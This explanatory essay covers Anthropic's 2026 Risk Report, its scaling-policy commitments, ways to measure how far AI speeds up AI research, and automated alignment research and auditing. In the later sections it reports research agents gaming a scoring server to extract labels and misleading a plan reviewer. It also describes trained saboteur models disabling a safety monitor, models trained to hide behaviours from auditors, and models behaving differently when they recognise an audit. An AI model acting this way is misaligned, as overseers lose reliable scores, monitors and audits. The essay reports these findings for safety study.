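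Anthropic rated none of the risks above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had become saturated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

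The report's most troubling disclosure was that Anthropic's existing filters against biological weapons had been missing from contractor traffic for months. ai.rud.is puts the gap at eleven months and reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 filters in May 2025, and an eleven-month gap in them ended by August 2026. The gap must therefore have been open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report, but the company did not find it while preparing the report.

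Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic presumably knows who most of them are, so the danger was probably much lower than if the filters had failed for everyone. The gap is still serious, because it shows that a company can have strong filters and not use them on all the traffic they should cover. Let $u$ be the share of harmful requests that bypass the filters entirely, and $m$ the share that get through when the filters do apply. The total share that gets through is

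$$u + (1-u)m$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the filters are not switched on for 2% of harmful requests ($u$) and miss 1% of the rest ($m$). About 3% of harmful requests then get through. Making the filters ten times better reduces this only to about 2.1%, while switching them on everywhere reduces it to 1%. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was a way to lower $m$. It would not have revealed a problem with $u$, because it tested how well the filters worked and not whether they were on everywhere.

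Regular reports can help with such problems because they make a company compare its safeguards with what it previously told the public. Once Anthropic had found the gap, its policy required it to disclose a lapse of this importance. Without that requirement, outsiders might never have heard about it. But a report every three to six months is a slow way to detect lapses. An automated check could send harmless test requests through every route to a model each day and raise an alarm if a filter didn't respond. Anthropic could then use Risk Reports to explain what went wrong.

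In *Anthropic Risk Report*, published in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that initial skepticism about the reports had been wrong. Anthropic had revealed alarming information it didn't have to reveal, and Mowshowitz now viewed the reports moderately more positively, on the assumption that the company hadn't left out the worst. Mowshowitz also wrote that a month's delay between the coverage date and publication now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

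### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay its models, but they apply only in certain competitive situations. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
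| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic used that same situation to justify the new policy, so the omission is deliberate. Unfortunately, this may also be the most likely situation, and the one where extra time for safety work would be most valuable.

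The condition about competitors' safety is hard to satisfy because it covers all of them. Suppose there are four competitors, and each has an independent 70% chance of providing strong evidence that its models are safe. The chance that all four do so is

$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

Anthropic may not know how capable a competitor's unreleased models are, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

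In its November determination about automated research, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models, but concluded, with some uncertainty, that its latest released model had not. The promise to delay applies to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could already be relevant. But the promise would bind the company only if there were clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic itself judges that evidence.

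A comparable clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its fixed requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic, by contrast, no longer has most of its fixed requirements.

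Under Anthropic's policy, if industry-wide risk is high and the company defends going ahead partly because others would create similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If that defense plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These requirements make it harder for executives to quietly use competition as an excuse, though the comparison may be speculative.

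### Did Anthropic break its promises?

Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but "they decide what is a good argument". Mowshowitz accepted that nobody can know every red line in advance, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic couldn't name any. The change looked like a broken promise to people who had supported the company because it had said it would pause.

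Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't back out of.

The defense is right about the formal rules, and the footnote added in version 2.0 supports it. But that footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's dangerous conduct. By its own account, Anthropic was preparing for a situation that had not yet arisen, and it rewrote the rule before the exception applied. It was entitled to do this, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep.

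Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, took a more favorable view overall. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. They valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, but noted that both rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything comparable.

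I find the honesty argument a persuasive reason to correct a misleading promise, but it doesn't show that the replacement offers as much protection.

 

Anthropic can still hold models back voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But outside the few competitive situations the policy covers, Anthropic alone decides when such a pause begins and ends.

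## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, but there is no standard measure of how much AI speeds up the work of building AI. The speedup matters for safety because test intervals, report cycles and security deadlines are all based on an assumed pace of capability progress. A company also needs to know whether its safety research is speeding up as much as its capability research, since the gap between them need not grow if it is.

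AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development. It ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of agents that choose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results.

### Why automation could widen the gap

Capability gains are often easier to score than safety gains, so agents can search for them automatically. A team can have a thousand agents propose changes to the training process, try each change on a small model, and keep the ones that raise its score on a capability benchmark. If agents searched the same way for changes that lower the measured rate of deception, some would only make the model better at hiding its deception.

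AI output can also grow faster than people can review it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, according to a company figure discussed by METR researcher Kwa (2026). Someone reviewing eight times as much code in the same hours can spend only an eighth as much time on each line. AI can do some of the reviewing, but people then have to decide how far to trust its reviews.

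Chan and colleagues add that researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Companies might also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to question a dangerous decision. But agents leave much fuller records of their work than people do, and a company can monitor them constantly, which employees wouldn't accept. Automation could also free up time for oversight, although researchers might spend it on capabilities instead.

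### Differential progress and the oversight gap

Suppose automation speeds up safety research by a factor of $r_S$ and capability research by a factor of $r_C$. Its effect on differential progress, the pace of safety compared with that of capabilities, is

$$\frac{r_S}{r_C}$$

A value below 1 means that automation favors capabilities, even if safety research is going faster than before.

The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Measuring it requires a definition of oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. They distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, because a company may have enough skilled reviewers and still skip reviews to save time.

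Suppose an engineering team makes 100 changes a week that need careful review and reviews 90 of them, leaving 10 unreviewed. With AI agents, the team makes 400 such changes a week. Better tools allow it to review up to 300, but under deadline pressure it reviews only 240, leaving 160 unreviewed. The company could truthfully announce that it reviews more than twice as much work as before, even though the number of unreviewed changes has grown 16-fold.

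The need for oversight also depends on how often agents make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes could do. If the agents were more reliable than the people they replaced, fewer of the 400 changes would need careful review.

### The 14 proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups, based on how a company would collect the data. They rate how feasible each metric is and how sensitive its results would be, for instance because the results could inform competitors or embarrass the company.

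| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 1. AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | 2. Controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | 3. Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches in a test | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | 4. Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate |
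| Experiments | 5. Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | 7. AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
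| Operations | 10. Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organization | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organization | 12. Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Organization | 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organization | 14. Actions AI may take with or without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

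A company that chooses its own metrics will probably start with task performance and staff surveys, which are easy to collect and may even attract customers or recruits. Counts of defects and subversion incidents would be better evidence of failing oversight, but they take more work to collect and look worse in public. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

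Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so they could look stable just before a sudden acceleration. If AI did nearly everything except choose the direction of research, that one human task could slow the whole process. Automating it might change the metrics only slightly but speed up progress greatly.

### Comparing safety work with capability work

The simplest way to look for differential progress is to test the same models on both safety and capability research. An evaluator might ask successive models to reproduce a paper on faster training and to find a hidden flaw in another model, then track how quickly they improve at each task. But most existing tests of this sort cover software engineering, and too few cover work such as interpretability or red-teaming. The two sets of tasks would also need to be similarly difficult. A rise from 40% to 60% on easy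 safety tasks and the same rise on hard capability tasks would not show equal progress.

Controlled comparisons are more realistic because they can measure how much AI helps the people who do the work. Researchers randomly assign tasks to people with and without AI, or compare human teams, AI agents and mixed teams on the same tasks. METR ran such trials with software developers. According to its February 2026 progress report, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, but more recent tools sped developers up.

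By then, 30% to 50% of the developers METR (2026) surveyed had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, which would mean the trial underestimated the speed-up. In a comparison of safety and capability teams, if capability engineers relied more on AI and withheld more tasks, the trial would underestimate their speed-up by more, and safety work would seem to be keeping up better than it was.

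Records of how people use AI agents are an easier alternative. In a prototype, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. The transcripts cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use an agent, and people also use agents for tasks they would otherwise not do. The estimates therefore don't measure how much faster the staff got through their work as a whole.

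Surveys are the cheapest option, and a company can easily sort the answers by team. But people are bad at judging their own speed-up, and their answers depend on what the question asks them to estimate. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4x to 2x. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

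In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey's sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

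### Time, defects and computing power

Time-tracking software could record researchers' work directly instead of relying on their answers to surveys. Chan and colleagues suggest having AI classify the activity on a researcher's screen as, for example, writing code, directing an agent or reviewing its output. A shift from writing to directing would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent on review would show how much oversight takes place. The software would raise privacy concerns and miss thinking done away from the computer. It would also count an hour of inattentive skimming the same as an hour of careful review.

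A company can learn how well the reviews work by randomly sampling AI-generated code and analyses and tracking which defects turn up later. This method comes closest to measuring the oversight gap directly, but it misses defects that are never found. The next table uses invented numbers to show how badly those missing defects could mislead a company.

| Serious defects | First year | Second year |
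| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in review | 30 | 30 |
| Found after review | 10 | 5 |
| Never found | 10 | 25 |
| Recorded share that escaped review | 25% | 14% |
| True share that escaped review | 40% | 50% |

In this example, AI errors become harder to notice, and the company's records show an improvement. With research results, experts may also disagree about whether an analysis is defective.

The distribution of computing power is easier to record because companies already track it closely. If the share used by agents working inside the company rose relative to the share serving customers, that would suggest more automation, though market conditions could also change the ratio. Chan and colleagues list categories including training, experiments and evaluation, but they don't separate safety experiments from capability experiments. A company would have to add that distinction before the metric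 could show whether safety teams were getting their share, which outsiders could never find out about OpenAI's 20% pledge.

### What a survey by team would show

Suppose a company surveys its researchers, and the average reported speed-up from AI is 2.0x on capability teams and 1.4x on safety teams. If the answers are accurate, then

$$\frac{1.4}{2.0} = 0.7$$

so safety researchers now get 30% less done relative to capability researchers than they did before. To restore the old balance of labor, the company would need about 43% more safety researchers, assuming that new ones are as productive as the current ones.

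A safety project that used to take 12 months now takes about 8.6, but in that time the capability teams do work that used to take them about 17 months. So although the project finishes sooner, the models advance more during it than they used to.

It doesn't follow that safety progress has fallen 30% behind. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, and faster researchers may just spend more time waiting for chips. In a simple economic model, the rate of progress is proportional to

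$$L^a C^{1-a}$$

where $L$ is research labor, $C$ is the computing power for experiments, and $a$ is the importance of labor. The next table keeps computing power fixed.

| Assumption | Capability progress | Safety progress | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only labor matters for both ($a = 1$) | 2.0x | 1.4x | 0.70 |
| Labor and computing power matter equally for both ($a = 0.5$) | 1.41x | 1.18x | 0.84 |
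| They matter equally for capabilities, but only labor matters for safety | 1.41x | 1.40x | 0.99 |

The same survey could therefore mean that safety work is falling well behind or almost keeping pace. If managers also moved chips away from the safety teams, the ratio could be lower than any in the table.

The difference between the teams might not be real, either. If 10 people on the safety teams and 40 on the capability teams answered, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group, the difference of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.3, which includes zero. The teams may also have understood the question differently. METR's respondents gave answers from 1.4x to 3x depending on whether they were judging value or speed, a wider range than the 0.6 difference in this example.

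Repeating the survey with the same questions would help show whether the difference between the teams is growing. A growing difference would be a reason to investigate even if people on both teams consistently give figures that are too high.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. In one, the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as observing or expecting progress at twice the normal rate. Anthropic has to compare the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial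 part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

The policy explains doubled progress with an example. In a normal year, computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of

$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

Doubled progress means two such years in one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Doubling the rate thus means squaring the yearly growth factor. Going from 9x to 18x would fall far short.

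If computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the rest:

$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3$$

That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. In the survey example, a 2.0x speed-up in labor makes algorithmic progress 1.41 times as fast if labor and computing power are equally important. Effective compute then grows about 14-fold in a year instead of ninefold, which amounts to about 1.2 normal years of progress.

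Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar model to estimate how large a speed-up in labor would be needed to double the pace of progress. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the overall acceleration comes from AI. That would require a 4x to 9x speed-up in labor. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of around 12x.

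Those reports may not mean much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for capturing general impressions rather than a clearly defined speed-up. Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up from the eightfold increase in merged code. Every model Kwa used for this estimate gave more than 2x from coding agents alone, but only if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the analysis. A range of 2x to 12x is too wide to settle whether progress has doubled, which is a good reason to measure the progress of the AI models themselves.

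### METR's study of Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's fuller list, which includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

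The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
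| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports at least two possible explanations for the lower result for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models.

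Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), was about 1.7x. Newer internal models make it harder to argue that there was a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue this, so outsiders who rely on released models may notice an acceleration months late.

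AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers only how fast the models improve on well-specified tasks. Progress may not have doubled on tasks that call for judgment, since AI does worse on them.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. Other causes had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the current acceleration to AI.

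METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, because publishing methods for faster AI research would make the safety problem worse. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

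### Why the early warning threshold may have been crossed

Alongside the study, METR published its review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had written in the public report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026), and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

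*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

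This seems to be the main reason METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. With uncertainty this large, an estimate of 1.97 is practically the same as 2. Treating METR's interval for AECI as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic could reasonably hold that it was probably still below the threshold, but the public version gave readers little idea of how close it was.

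METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two judgments are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of research. Faster research leaves less time to prepare for later models, but it doesn't mean the current ones can cause a catastrophe.

Cotra, who didn't work on the study or see the redacted parts, argued that the public findings already met Anthropic's definition. Just before METR published the findings, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, it announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models. The definition covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so the company could act before the evidence from finished models was conclusive.

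### Success rates and time saved

In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time.

A company can also measure acceleration by recording how often agents complete the research tasks that people give them. These tasks are real work, so the measure is less artificial than a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As they come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They might also learn which tasks agents tend to fail and keep those for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

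A success rate also says little about time saved unless one knows how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, someone has to check every result, and a person redoes the task whenever the agent fails. With a checking time of $k$ hours and a success rate of $p$, the average human time per task is

$$k + 3(1-p)$$

The next table compares two invented success rates.

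| Success rate | Average human time if checking takes 30 minutes | Average human time if checking takes 90 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (earlier agents) | 2.75 hours | 3.75 hours |
| 50% (later agents) | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The later agents save a third of the time when checking is quick, but nothing when it takes 90 minutes. Safety research is likely to include more work that is slow to check than capability research, so the same agents could speed up capability teams and do little for safety teams.

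### What companies publish now

Companies commonly publish their models' results on research tasks and misalignment tests. Anthropic has also released some staff survey results, and OpenAI has described how AI speeds up its research. Individual incidents of AI subversion have become public, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, but neither company appears to publish a regular count. METR saw data on Anthropic's headcount and training computation under terms that let the company redact the data.

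None of these measurements appears to separate safety work from capability work. AECI measures only capabilities, and METR had no equivalent index to show whether safety research at Anthropic had also doubled in speed. Anthropic already surveys its staff about AI use, so it could begin to fill this gap by publishing the answers separately for its safety and capability teams.

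## Using AI to do the safety research

If AI speeds up capability research, safety research may keep up only by using the same tools. Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable models help build more capable models, and in the other, they help people learn to handle such models safely. The first loop is already running at OpenAI, where Kahn reports that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. If the second loop still depends on a few human researchers, they will probably run out of time.

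OpenAI's Superalignment team relied on this argument in 2023, when it planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run many copies of it. Carlsmith's reason to start with such a researcher is that anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build a safe AI that does research as well as the best people, so building that AI can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence and may be much easier.

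Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, later moved to Anthropic and worked on the best-known test of the idea so far.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The experiment used weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Leike's team at OpenAI had also studied. It is a small-scale version of people training models smarter than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model might copy the weak model's mistakes, or it might use what it already knows to avoid them.

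Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score a method by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97.

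In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, both very small by current standards. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent had an isolated workspace but shared findings and code with the others, and submitted its predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

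The comparison favors the agents because the two people were adapting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 could reflect luck. Results on other data are better evidence. The next table combines figures from the technical report with the scores in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published in April.

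| Method | Where the researchers tried it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best method | Original chat task | PGR of 0.97 |
| Best method | Mathematics | PGR of 0.94 |
| Best method | Coding | PGR of 0.47, about twice the human baseline |
| Second method | Mathematics | PGR of 0.75 |
| Second method | Coding | Made performance worse |
| A method that scored 0.78 on the chat task | Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | Gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise |

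Anthropic's summary calls the method in the last row the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. Neither document reports a production test of the best method, so the failure is weaker evidence about the agents' best work than the summary implies.

The method failed because it relied on the strong model's preferences between answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for the preferences was too simple. More generally, they found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had been given. This is a limitation for a safety method, because a company needs the method to work on its next model.

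The researchers still contributed something by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still almost tripled the human score. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed each step of the work.

### How the agents cheated

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student ignore the teacher and pick that answer. On the coding data, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs and used the results.

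Another trick was to work out the correct answers from the scoring server's results. Agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose or fell, which gave them the labels of the examples they were least sure about.

Nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was as strict as around ten attempts in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. It could do so because the researchers understood the task well enough to recognize a shortcut.

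### The August follow-up

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with more familiar safety problems. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

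The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. If $c_i$ is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $i$, the combined score over $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean:

$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. The agents therefore couldn't score well by specializing in one test. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark secret and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

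The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Anyone repeating this work on a new kind of failure will therefore need several good benchmarks first.

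Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages their best methods across several runs, while the human figure averages six people's proposals. The agents beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The 28 people in the full study had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, but it does suggest that agents can do a lot of trial and error cheaply, since the model cost about $4 an hour and the study paid people $150 an hour.

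The study also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, and its score was the best of more than 50 attempts. The two models were also close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas a person supervising a superintelligence would face a much larger difference.

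Cheating was rarer this time. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three steps.

### Automated auditing

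Developers also use AI to check finished models. In automated auditing, one model tests another for unwanted behavior. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an auditor model simulates situations over several turns of conversation, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

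Researchers can test whether an audit would catch a dangerous model by building one on purpose. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), training three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixing them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, changed it so that it detected nothing. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results.

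The researcher classified all five correctly. Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but the evidence got lost when the system combined thousands of results. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for bad behavior and the rest score 3. The average is then

$$\frac{20 \times 9 + 2{,}080 \times 3}{2{,}100} \approx 3.06$$

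which looks almost the same as a model with no sabotage at all. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. This should be a fairly easy weakness to fix, and the harmless models in the test behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. In another respect the test was easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

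Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Condition | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
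| With Petri's transcripts as well | 30.9% |
| With the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool had another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Other tools were less useful because the agent often ignored them, or followed a false lead from one instead of continuing to explore by itself. In one case, it read a description of a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and mistook this for sycophancy.

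Haiku 4.5 was small even for its time, so a current agent would probably do better. But every model in the benchmark was concealing something, so the results don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Too many false alarms would create more work for the people the auditor was meant to help.

Models may also behave well because they recognize an audit. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code from deployment can make audits more convincing. When Anthropic tested this, the share of comparisons in which the audit was judged more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so most audits still looked less realistic than what they were compared with.

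### The verification problem

All these experiments gave the agents a task with a known answer or a score. Much of safety research has neither. Compare two assignments an agent might get:

- Train a small model to resist jailbreaks. A program can send it harmful requests it has never seen, count how often it complies, and check that it is still good at mathematics.
- Read all the evidence about a new frontier model and estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing its own aims. No answer key exists, and experts may disagree about what the evidence means. If the estimate is too optimistic, the company may find out only after the model has done serious harm.

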